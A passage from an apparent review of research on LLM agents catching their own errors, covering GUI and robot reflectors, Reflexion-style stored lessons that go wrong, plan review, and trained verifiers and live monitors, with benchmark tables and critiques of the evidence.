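| Ma and colleagues | OSWorld-Verified, Kimi-K2.5 | Usual and new reflector | 52.4% → 59.7% | 16% more time per task* |
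| Ma and colleagues | WindowsAgentArena, Kimi-K2.5 | Usual and new reflector | 47.4% → 52.9% | 13% more time per task* |
| Guo and colleagues | MobileWorld, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | No separate reflection, then a trained reflector | 29.1% → 46.2% | 64% more input tokens |

*Average over four acting models.

Reflection accounts for only part of the largest gain, from 14.6% to 34.7%. Adding examples of reflection to the supervised training raised success to 23.6%. The rest came from a new method of training on the agent's own runs, which taught the model to recognise its mistakes but also showed it what it should have done in the first place.

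The gains from the new desktop reflector are fairly reliable. Ma and colleagues ran each main comparison three times, and overall success rose for all four models on both benchmarks. The new reflector also did some harm. On OSWorld-Verified, among the tasks that at least one version failed, it turned 12.7% from failure to success and 3.3% from success to failure. On the Windows tasks, the shares were 10.2% and 4.3%. Some of these changes would presumably have occurred between any two runs.

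Improving the reflector doesn't remove every failure it seemed to cause. In the GUI-Owl-32B runs, failures attributed to the reflector fell by 34, but total failures fell by only 24. In spreadsheet tasks, failures attributed to the reflector fell from 23 to 11, while total failures rose from 37 to 41. An agent that gets past one bad judgement may fail later for another reason.

Going back also works only some of the time. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) reports that its desktop agent tried to backtrack in 35.8% of tasks and returned to a valid state in 65.5% of attempts, which took an average of 2.7 steps. Returning to a valid state gives the agent another chance at the task but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. On Mobile3M, the recorded map makes going back easier than it would be on a real phone.

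### False alarms and missed errors

Wu, Gao and colleagues report that their error detector flagged 44% of the wrong actions and 3.5% of the correct ones on Mobile3M. The later correction fixed 2.4% of all actions and made 0.8% wrong, a net gain of 1.6 points. The agent became slightly worse at typing text, probably because typing changes the page so little.

Guo and colleagues compared reflectors on 1,082 steps from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. They counted a step as sound if it had its intended effect and helped with the task. One of the reflectors was their own Q-Reflector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 880 checked steps. They then tested the reflectors in live runs of 117 MobileWorld tasks, with MAI-UI-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B as the acting models.

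| Reflector | Sound steps rejected | Unsound steps accepted | Tasks solved by MAI-UI | Tasks solved by GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25 | 34 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 4.1% | 52.9% | 32 | – |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 7.7% | 42.2% | – | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.6% | 4.9% | 34 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 5.5% | 35 | 46 |
| GUI-Reflection-8B | 15.2% | 70.8% | 34 | 46 |
| Q-Reflector | 13.2% | 23.9% | 42 | 54 |

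The two acting models accepted about half of the unsound steps when they served as reflectors, which fits the concern about repeated misreadings. Using the same model to act and reflect weakens the check, but reflection still helped MAI-UI complete 7 more tasks and GUI-Owl 15 more.

GUI-Reflection-8B, the model from Wu, Ma and colleagues, recognised 94% of the unfulfilled purposes in their own test but accepted 71% of the unsound steps in Guo and colleagues' test. Each false purpose in the first test belonged to a different action, whereas a real failed click may look much more like a successful one. Guo and colleagues also asked whether the step helped with the task. High accuracy on constructed errors may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on an agent's own errors.

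Very different reflectors produced similar gains. GPT-5.2 rejected almost half of the sound steps, and GUI-Reflection-8B accepted most of the unsound ones, but MAI-UI solved 34 tasks with either. One explanation is that false alarms did little damage in this harness, because they only added a hint to the agent's next input. In a system like Mobile-Agent-v2, which goes back a page after an "erroneous" verdict, a false alarm could undo progress.

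The hint also told the agent not to repeat the same coordinates or text. That instruction alone might stop an agent from repeating a useless swipe, even if the reflector misread the screen. Guo and colleagues didn't test the hint without a reflector, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from correct judgements. Each setting had only one scored attempt per task, so a difference of a few tasks between reflectors could be chance.

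The reflection agent in *Mobile-Agent-V* (2025) made little difference on tasks where the base agent already did well and helped more on complex ones, as expected from the earlier arithmetic of rescue and harm.

### Robots and simulated households

Robots can misjudge a scene just as agents can misjudge a screen, and a dropped object may be harder to recover from than a wrong click. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Reflective Test-Time Planning, a method in which the robot reflects before and after it acts and uses those reflections to retrain its own models during the task.

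The method uses three copies of one model. The first proposes several actions. The second comments on each and scores it from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. The third assesses the result using observations from before and after the action, plus a signal indicating whether the action physically succeeded.

An action can succeed at first and cause trouble later. For example, the robot may put a small object in the only compartment that could have held a large one. So after leaving a room, after repeated failures, or once it has recorded a set number of steps, the third copy reassesses earlier actions with hindsight. It gives each a new score s, which becomes a reward

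r = 2s/100 − 1.

Training then minimises −r·log p(a), where r is the reward and p(a) is the probability the first copy assigns to action a. A score of 80 gives a reward of 0.6 and makes the action more likely, while a score of 20 gives −0.6 and makes it less likely. The second copy learns to predict the hindsight comments before the robot acts.

Hong and colleagues built two simulated benchmarks. In Long-Horizon Household, a robot moves through several rooms to fit objects into tight spaces, select the most suitable item or prepare things in the right order. In Cupboard Fitting, a robot arm puts coloured shapes into compartments.

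| Version | Household tasks solved | Objects that fitted in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of reflection | 10.4% | 44.5% |
| Reflection before acting only | 12.5% | 45.2% |
| Reflection after acting only | 11.5% | 53.5% |
| Both | 33.7% | 60.2% |

Scoring actions in advance added little on either benchmark unless the robot also learned from what happened. Hong and colleagues conclude that reflection before acting and reflection after acting depend on each other. The household results support this, but on the cupboard tasks, reflection after acting produced more than half of the gain by itself. Hindsight also mattered, since the robot solved only 15.6% of household tasks when it trained on its immediate assessments instead, with about four times the computing overhead.

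The household figure of 33.7% is probably optimistic because it was the best result from 15 combinations of initial training data and training length. The others ranged from 7.5% to 24.8%. Judging by the percentages, each type of task also seems to have had only about 30 to 60 examples.

These experiments also don't test whether a robot would notice a failure from the images alone, because the simulator told the third copy whether the robot had grasped an object. They do show that a robot can learn from failures that something else reports.

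The method also helped a real robot arm without further training on that arm. The share of objects that fitted into any compartment rose from 13.1% to 40.6%, but the share in the correct compartment rose only from 4.5% to 13.4%.

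## What happens when a wrong reflection is stored and reused?

The robot in the previous experiment learned from its failures by retraining its own models. Many LLM agents use a simpler method. They write down a lesson after a failed attempt, and the harness puts it into the context of later attempts. A wrong lesson can therefore remain after the run that produced it, even if the environment is reset.

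### How Reflexion turns a failure into a lesson

The best-known design of this kind comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a pass or a fail.
3. After a fail, a model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a diagnosis with advice for next time.
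4. The harness resets the environment and starts a new attempt with the diagnosis in the context.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The harness usually keeps only the last one to three reflections to save space.

In one AlfWorld run, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then walked to desk 2 and couldn't switch on the lamp from there. In its reflection, the agent said it had failed because it hadn't looked for the lamp first. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The note about the lamp's location probably helped, but the diagnosis was doubtful and the agent didn't follow it.

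GPT-4 solved 80.1% of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, without Reflexion and 91.0% with it. The higher score was a record in 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The agent had more feedback than a pass or a fail, because it wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its program against them and read the results before reflecting.

Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems, removing the tests and the written reflection in turn. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 68% with both. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the experiments in which models reflected on single answers unaided.

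The agent's own tests could also mislead it. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. Programs that passed all the agent's tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submitted these wrong programs without reflecting on them.

### When the agent invents the cause

A pass-or-fail signal provides at most one bit of information. Identifying one wrong action among 30 equally likely candidates takes about 4.9 bits (log₂ 30), so most of the information needed for the diagnosis has to come from the trajectory. If the trajectory doesn't reveal the cause, the model can still write a plausible explanation.

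In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for invented diagnoses in published Reflexion logs. The agent used GPT-3.5-Turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 AlfWorld tasks. In 50 tasks it failed at least once and wrote a reflection. Dixit and colleagues called a task's memory "frozen" if at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. Sixteen of the 50 tasks (32%) met this definition.

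They then counted a reflection as false if it didn't mention the task's object. By this measure, all 121 reflections in the 16 frozen tasks were false, or about eight per task. The longest series had 14 reflections. In that task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment restated the task at every reset.

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with up to ten attempts each, using several changes:

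| Version | Tasks solved (of 16) | Reflections naming the right object | Average share of near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0 reported | 0% | 0.64 |
| No memory between attempts | 2 | – | – |
| Reflection must quote the failed step | 2 | – | – |
| A program lists the failed steps | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Original method with GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

In the fourth version, a simple program searched the trajectory for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the reflection prompt. This nearly ended the copying. The new prompt also restated the task, which alone may explain why the reflections named the right object. Naming the object rarely led to success. GPT-4o-mini named it every time and still failed 14 tasks.

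The most direct evidence of harm comes from two tasks that took the agent 7 and 8 attempts with memory, but only one each without it. Removing the memory didn't help in the other 14 tasks.

The study needs an independent check for two reasons. First, its figures for the original logs conflict. The results table lists no task as solved within ten attempts, but according to the text, the frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, and 12 of the 16 individual counts are below ten. If the agent solved those 12, it did better with its supposedly false memories than with no memories.

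The second reason is that the count of zero in 121 could come from mismatched numbering. Dixit and colleagues took the right object for each game from the name of its folder. If the folders were numbered differently from the logs, sound reflections would seem to describe the wrong task. They don't report comparing the folder names with the task text in the logs, or how often reflections named the right object in the other 34 tasks. Either would help rule out a mismatch.

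The amount of copying is the safer result because it doesn't depend on the folder names. Memory was frozen in 55 of 67 WebShop tasks (82%), where the agent also learned only that it had failed, and in 4 of 23 HumanEval problems (17%), where it saw test results. This fits the idea that specific feedback keeps reflections from going stale, although shopping and programming differ in many other ways. Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop runs after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful reflections.

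Specific feedback doesn't guarantee a correction either. When Dixit and colleagues gave the agent the exact failing test in the four frozen HumanEval problems, it solved two, as before. In the two where it still had to reflect, it copied itself more than it had originally.

### A lesson that prevents its own correction

Whether an agent discovers that a stored lesson is false depends on what the lesson leads it to do. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to an online service always returns an error. The agent stops making the call, so it never sees the call succeed.

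A little arithmetic shows how long this can last. Let ε be the chance that the agent makes the call during a task in spite of the lesson, and g the chance that the call then works. The agent will see it work after an average of

1 / (ε·g)

tasks. If the call works 90% of the time and the agent still tries it in every second task, that takes about two tasks. If it tries in one task out of a hundred, it takes about 111, and if it obeys the lesson completely, it never happens.

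The opposite mistake, believing that a broken call works, is easier to correct because the agent will make the call and get an error. False lessons about what to avoid are therefore likely to last longer than false lessons about what to do, at least where failures are visible.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play a game by keeping notes. Its memory file contained the false claim that the "place" action couldn't stack blocks reliably and that the agent should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Because only the note changed, this is good evidence that the note had kept the towers shorter. An agent that always throws its blocks also gets few chances to see that placing them works.

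An agent may follow a false lesson from memory even when it has the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a maths problem whose answer was 61. The agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling, so it answered 122, although it recognised in the same response that 61 was correct. This is a single case, but it suggests that evidence against a false lesson may not be enough, and that the agent may need to remove the lesson from memory.

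### When many tasks share one rule

Reflexion reuses its lessons only for further attempts at the same task, which limits the damage a wrong lesson can do. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that carries lessons over to new tasks. The agent first collects successful and failed attempts at training tasks. A language model then compares them and maintains a list of general rules. Each new rule starts with a score of 2. The model can raise the score by endorsing or editing the rule and lower it by voting against the rule, which is removed if its score reaches zero. The harness then puts the whole list into the context of every new task.

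The rules helped overall: on HotpotQA, the agent answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for ReAct. But when the model also read the agent's own reflections while writing the rules, accuracy fell to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some reflections contained invented claims, which misled the model as it wrote the rules. They didn't inspect individual rules to confirm this, but the drop is large, and the model had the successful and failed attempts in both versions.

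One false rule in ExpeL's list can affect every later task. The model's votes on the rules offer limited protection because they are based on recorded attempts, so a rule can gain support without being tested. However, the rules can't distort the attempts they come from, because ExpeL collects all its attempts before it writes any rules.

An agent that keeps learning while it works loses that protection. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can then reproduce itself. The agent acts on a false rule, the trajectory records the action, and a model that later extracts lessons from the trajectory writes the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't stop this, because the trajectories it shaped are still in memory.

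One experiment compared two versions of an agent over ten rounds of learning. Both could write guidance for the task at hand, but one stored it for later tasks, while the other discarded it, keeping only the trajectories and outcomes. The table shows success on new tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, AlfWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
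| Qwen3-Coder-Next, AlfWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding was better in all four cases, and much better for the weaker model. The comparison doesn't show that false rules caused the difference, because guidance that was right for one task may suit the next one badly. The paper's only evidence that errors are reproduced is a statistical association between earlier rules and later ones.

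The same paper reran ExpeL on newer models, and the results suggest that a shared rule list can help one model but hurt another. In AlfWorld, ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0% but cut Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Storing trajectories instead of rules can also spread errors. Some agents retrieve past runs as examples to imitate. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how these agents can copy the errors in an example and then store the result as a new example. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs.

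### Two routes from one wrong answer

In a conversation, a wrong answer can also persist because the user believes it and bases the next question on it. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the AlfWorld refresh tests, measured this effect separately from persistence through memory.

They built 144 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's answer with either a correct version or a wrong one that differed in a single claim. They could show one version to the program that updates the memory and the other to the simulated user, which gave four continuations:

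| | User sees the correct answer | User sees the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory stores the correct answer** | No error | Error through questions only |
| **Memory stores the wrong answer** | Error through memory only | Error through both |

Comparing each continuation with the error-free one gives the effect of each route. The assistants were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B.

When the error could enter through both memory and the user's questions, the wrong claim appeared in the assistant's next answer 58 percentage points more often than without the error for Qwen, and 64 points more often for OLMo. Twelve turns after the error, these effects had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. But the error often remained in memory after it had left the conversation, and the assistant could still repeat it when asked directly. Errors that entered through memory generally lasted longer than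 those that entered through the user's questions. Both routes together did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and often less.

Whether the error persisted depended largely on how the memory worked. The error gradually disappeared when the assistant rewrote a single summary after every turn, but the wrong entry remained when the assistant stored each exchange separately.

Xiao and colleagues then repaired some of the Qwen conversations three turns after the error. Restoring the correct conversation history removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. This suggests that some of the error would also survive if an agent deleted a false lesson but kept the trajectories the lesson had shaped.

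Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the memory had stored the wrong claim, so these figures show what happens after an error is stored but not how often errors are stored. The researchers also had an error-free copy of each conversation to restore from, which a real system lacks. Nobody in these conversations was carrying out a task, so an agent that acts on its memory could behave differently.

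### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

Du recommends that an agent cite the episodes behind each lesson. For example, it could record that a service is unreliable only if it can point to three specific failures. People could then check those failures, though Du notes that they might not be typical. The survey presents no test of this idea. In the closest test, Dixit and colleagues made the agent quote the failed step, and it solved no more tasks than an agent with no memory.

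Du also proposes that lessons should expire after a time and that agents should check new lessons against old ones for contradictions, again without test results. By the earlier arithmetic, expiry should help most with lessons about what to avoid, because the agent then tries the forbidden action again. But the agent also repeats real mistakes whenever a true lesson expires. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that few systems check a record between writing it and using it, and that agents frequently act on outdated records.

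An agent can also store lessons in a form that prompts it to test them. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes keeping several possible explanations, each with a probability. After a failed call, the agent might record that the service is probably down temporarily but possibly gone for good, which gives it a reason to try again. The prompts in *MemGuard* (2026) require the model to phrase a lesson from a failure as a condition or a check. If the agent stored "check that the service responds before relying on it" instead of "never use this service", it would find out when the service was working again.

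There is better evidence for checking a result before storing it. The robot in *AGM* (2026) works through a list of subgoals and keeps a note of which one it has reached. It succeeded 32.0% of the time when it updated the note after every attempt, and 100.0% of the time when it waited for evidence that it had achieved the subgoal. Both versions used the same subgoals and control model. The benefit was smaller on tasks where a failed action was obvious and couldn't be undone. A progress note is also much easier to verify than a general lesson, because it concerns one fact about the present.

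To check a general lesson, an agent has to try it on more than the task it came from. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared agents that stored every lesson with agents that stored only those that improved a second attempt at the original task. The selective agents still didn't keep improving over a long series of lessons, presumably because a lesson can help on one task and hurt performance on others. Trying each lesson on further tasks exposed some of the harmful ones, and limiting when they applied made some of them usable again.

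Some false records will get through any check, so the other contents of an agent's memory also matter. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false details in an assistant's memory of conversations that included images. These details raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when another record or the original image did.

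## Which additions to the loop catch errors that self-reflection misses?

Checks on stored lessons take effect only after a run ends. Other additions to the loop act earlier or use a second reader that didn't make the error. They differ mainly in what they read and when they act.

| Addition | What it reads | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before execution | A plan or a proposed action, and the run so far | Before the agent acts | More model calls |
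| Separate verifier | The steps of a run | During the run or after it | A second model, and sometimes several runs of the same task |
| Feedback on the root error | A failed run | Before the next attempt | A diagnosis and another attempt |
| Training | Many earlier runs | Before anyone uses the agent | Collecting runs, and computing time |

### Checking a plan before acting on it

Most reflection methods start only after an action has gone wrong. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the agent's plan before the agent starts on it. In a reviewing call, the model reads the plan, the run so far and a short list of common planning errors. If the plan seems to contain one of these errors, the model rewrites it.

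The list came from an agent's past runs. The agent attempted questions from HotpotQA and a similar collection, MuSiQue, three times each. Where some attempts succeeded and others failed, a language model compared them and described the difference. After merging the descriptions and removing the narrow ones by hand, the researchers had three errors left:

- The plan doesn't confirm that an answer meets every condition in the task.
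- It relies on an unsuitable tool.
- It checks the content of a source too superficially.

Each entry includes an example of success and one of failure. In a task to identify an actor, for instance, the agent checked its candidate against a specific condition in one attempt and got the right answer, but skipped that check in another and named the wrong actor.

The agent can also request a new plan during the run, and the model reviews each new plan in the same way. One GAIA task was about a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. After 14 steps of error pages and irrelevant results, the agent planned to download an image of the site's banner from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The review flagged that the agent's page-reading tool can't retrieve images. The revised plan was to read the archived page's text instead, which led to the answer.

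The review worked here because the agent already had the information about its tools. The list of errors adds knowledge from other runs, but no facts about the current environment. In the silent `cd` run, a plan review couldn't have revealed that the move would fail. At best, the agent would have added a step to confirm the folder.

Wang, Cao and colleagues tested PreFlect on the 165 GAIA validation tasks, with one attempt per task. All versions in the table used the open-source framework Smolagents, with the same tools and 20-step limit.

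| Version | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagents alone | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| With Reflexion | 49.7% | 52.7% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3% | – |
| PreFlect without new plans during the run | 51.5% | – |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% | 59.4% |

With GPT-4.1, the full method solved 20 more tasks than Smolagents alone, compared with 7 more without the list and 9 more without re-planning. The two parts seem to work better together, but a gap of a few tasks could be chance. PreFlect also raised the score of another agent framework, OWL, from 50.3% to 60.6%, which makes the overall gain more credible.

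The results were less clear on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. With GPT-4.1, PreFlect answered 83 correctly, compared with 79 for Reflexion and 78 for Self-Refine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect and Self-Refine both answered 81 correctly, but PreFlect gave 13 wrong answers and declined to answer 6 questions, while Self-Refine gave 17 wrong answers and declined 2.

The extra reviews were cheap. They raised the cost of running the GAIA tasks with GPT-4.1 from $46.31 to $54.48, an increase of about 41 cents for each additional task solved.

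The reviewer found faults in 74% of the updated plans. About 65% of the faults were missing checks on the task's conditions, and 33% were unsuitable tools. Nobody labelled the plans independently, so these figures don't show how many objections were justified. A false alarm about a plan probably does less damage than one in the middle of an action, although the model might still replace a good plan with a worse one.

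Wang, Cao and colleagues argue that reviewing a plan early is especially valuable when an action can't be undone, such as deleting an important file. Their benchmarks mostly involve finding information, so they don't test this claim. A simple filter on dangerous commands is unlikely to be enough, because whether it is safe to delete a directory depends on its contents, which the command doesn't show. When Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions, a keyword search would have missed 77% of the actions that a language model found by reading the whole run.

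### Preparing a second choice for each action

An earlier method prepares for a mistake without trying to predict what it will be. In *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses an action and names alternatives in case that choice is wrong. The harness saves the alternatives and carries out the first choice. The model then judges whether the result fits the current part of its plan. If it doesn't, the harness returns to the earlier web page and tries an alternative. The agent writes a new plan only when it has no alternatives left.

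In one task, the agent had to answer a question about a picture frame that a customer had bought in November 2022, and the order history showed three orders from that month. The agent could open one and save the other two as alternatives. If the first order contained no picture frame, the agent could go back and open the next without rethinking its plan.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. After seven rounds of attempts, it had solved 23.5% of the tasks. Their own implementation of LATS, which searches through a tree of possible actions, solved 22.7%. An agent that revised its plan only after a failure solved 19.8%.

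The agent leads LATS by only six or seven tasks, but the difference in re-planning is clearer. The agent revised its plan an average of 0.64 times per task, compared with 1.16 for LATS and 2.03 for the simpler agent. Wang, Li and colleagues list the large number of model calls the method needs as a limitation.

The experiment also doesn't separate the value of having alternatives from the value of checking each result. The method depends on the agent being able to return to an earlier state, which is easy when it can reload a web address. It would be of little use after the agent had sent an email or deleted a database.

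### Can a separate model find the first mistake?

A separate verifier avoids the bias of judging its own plan, but it still has to find the error. Rahman and colleagues tested this ability on TRAVERSE, their benchmark of labelled runs. Each of six large models read a complete run and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found no mistake.

The table shows how often each model named the exact step of the mistake in runs that contained one. The last two columns cover bug-fixing runs and show how often the model flagged a mistake when there was one and when there wasn't. The false-alarm rates are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall.

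| Judge | Exact step, bug fixing | Exact step, terminal | Runs with a mistake flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

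Every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs in each domain. An exact match is a strict test, since human annotators didn't always agree on the step either. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the labelled mistake in 49% of bug-fixing runs and 54% of terminal runs. In a run of 28 steps, two steps picked at random would be within three steps of each other a little under a quarter of the time. The judges therefore often identified roughly where a run went wrong.

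On biological data analysis, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63% of runs. Those runs were much shorter, averaging about 12 steps, and only 38 of them had a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to detect that a run contains a mistake than to find the step. They measure detection with an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) and recall R (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags):

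F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best scores were 69.9% for bug fixing and 88.2% for terminal tasks. These are much higher than the scores for finding the step, but they depend heavily on how many runs contain a mistake. In the bug-fixing set, 306 of 600 runs contain one, so a judge that flagged every run would have 51% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 67.5%. In the terminal set, where 541 of 721 runs contain a mistake, the same judge would score 85.7%.

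The best judges therefore scored only about two points higher than a judge that flags everything. GPT-5.5 flagged almost all the terminal runs that contained a mistake, but also about 80% of those that didn't. A harness that interrupted the agent whenever GPT-5.5 flagged a run would interrupt most of the runs without mistakes.

### A small verifier trained on labelled runs

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, based on a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the other judges. Scout reads a run, reasons about each step and labels it correct or incorrect.

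To create training examples for Scout, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash runs with every step labeled and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 terminal and bug-fixing runs. It then trained with reinforcement learning, writing its own analyses and receiving higher rewards for more accurate ones.

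The design of the reward matters because most steps are correct, so a verifier that approves everything is usually right. For a run with at least one mistake, let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The step score is the product R_c·R_i. For a clean run, the step score is 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

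r = 0.7 × (step score) + 0.3 × v,

where v is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 if not.

As an example, suppose that a run has 30 steps, of which 3 are incorrect.

| Scout's labels | Average of R_c and R_i | Product | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two mistakes caught, three sound steps wrongly flagged | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

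A reward based on the average would give Scout half marks for approving every step. The product is zero unless Scout both catches a mistake and approves some sound steps. The term v helps early in training, when Scout may not catch any mistakes. Training compares four analyses of the same run, and if the product were zero for all four, Scout could learn nothing from the step score.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges on 258 runs held out from its training, and that it could still locate mistakes in biological data analysis, which wasn't in its training data. They take this as evidence that a model can learn to find mistakes from good labels, and that a larger general model doesn't necessarily have this skill.

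### Choosing a run is not correcting one

To test whether Scout is useful, Rahman and colleagues used it to choose among several complete runs of the same task. Scout estimated the probability that each run was correct, and they kept the run with the highest estimate.

| Benchmark | Single attempts | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
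| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 75.6% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | – | – | 53.2% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the large gain on Terminal-Bench partly to the training data, most of which came from terminal tasks. If some tasks appeared in both the training data and the test, that overlap could also have contributed.

The gain on SWE-bench is small and depends on the comparison. The 75.6% is Claude Opus 4.6's score on single attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8%, and choosing with Scout improves on that by only 1.2 points. As the selector, Scout beat Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks out of 500.

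Scout chooses among runs without repairing them, so it only increases the chance that the user receives a run without a fatal error. It can't help if every run fails. This happens more often than it would if attempts failed independently, because failures are concentrated in hard tasks, where an agent may make the same false assumption each time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 81.8% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.182⁵).

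The agent also has to carry out each task several times, about five on Terminal-Bench, three on SWE-bench and 16 on BixBench, where the gain was 3 points. Each benchmark run gets a fresh environment, but an agent working on a company's real database can't do the same job five times and discard four of the results unless someone provides copies of the database.

Scout may also favour a run that solves the task but does damage on the way, because unsafe actions were often labelled as correct in its training data.

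### Watching a run while it happens

A verifier can help correct a run only if it notices the error while the agent can still act on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a live monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run, without knowing how the run ended, and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. The researchers created 2,659 partial runs by cutting 600 terminal runs, half of which had failed, at different points.

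The monitor was correct in 82% of the cases where it classified a run as past lock-in. But it detected at most 28.8% of the partial runs that had passed lock-in, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

Of the 1,794 runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, 66% failed. If the monitor caught 8.7% of those failures in time and the agent repaired every one, the overall success rate would rise by less than 6 percentage points. The actual gain could be somewhat higher, because a warned agent might recover from a state that no agent recovered from unaided, or much lower, because agents often fail to use a warning.

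The monitor performed very differently when it received only the task's name than when it also received the core requirements.

| Cause of the error | Recognised with the name only | Recognised with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |

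Problems in the environment tend to show in the agent's behaviour, so giving the monitor the requirements did little to help detect them. But a run can look competent when the agent has neglected a requirement and its output is wrong. For example, the monitor can't detect that a file is in the wrong format unless it has been given the format the user wanted.

The monitor wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs, with or without the list of requirements, so the list didn't simply make it flag difficult tasks more often. The better result with the list is therefore good evidence that a verifier should receive an explicit statement of what the agent has to achieve. Even with the list, though, the monitor missed more than three quarters of the neglected requirements.

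### Feedback aimed at the root error

After a run fails, a diagnosis can still improve the next attempt. *AgentDebug*, the method that accompanies AgentErrorTaxonomy, is based on the idea that one root error can spread through the agent's later decisions, so it gives feedback on that error rather than on the final symptom. In the `cd` run, useful feedback would be to confirm the folder after step 2, while feedback on the final symptom might only be to fix the `git add` command.

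*AgentDebugX*, an open-source toolkit, divides debugging into four stages: detecting a failure, attributing it to a cause, proposing a recovery and running the agent again. Its DeepDebug component diagnoses the failure by reading the whole run, investigating it over several turns and cross-examining the result. With each of the two open models it used, DeepDebug was more accurate on the Who&When collection than the other methods tested, but its best strict accuracy was below 30%.

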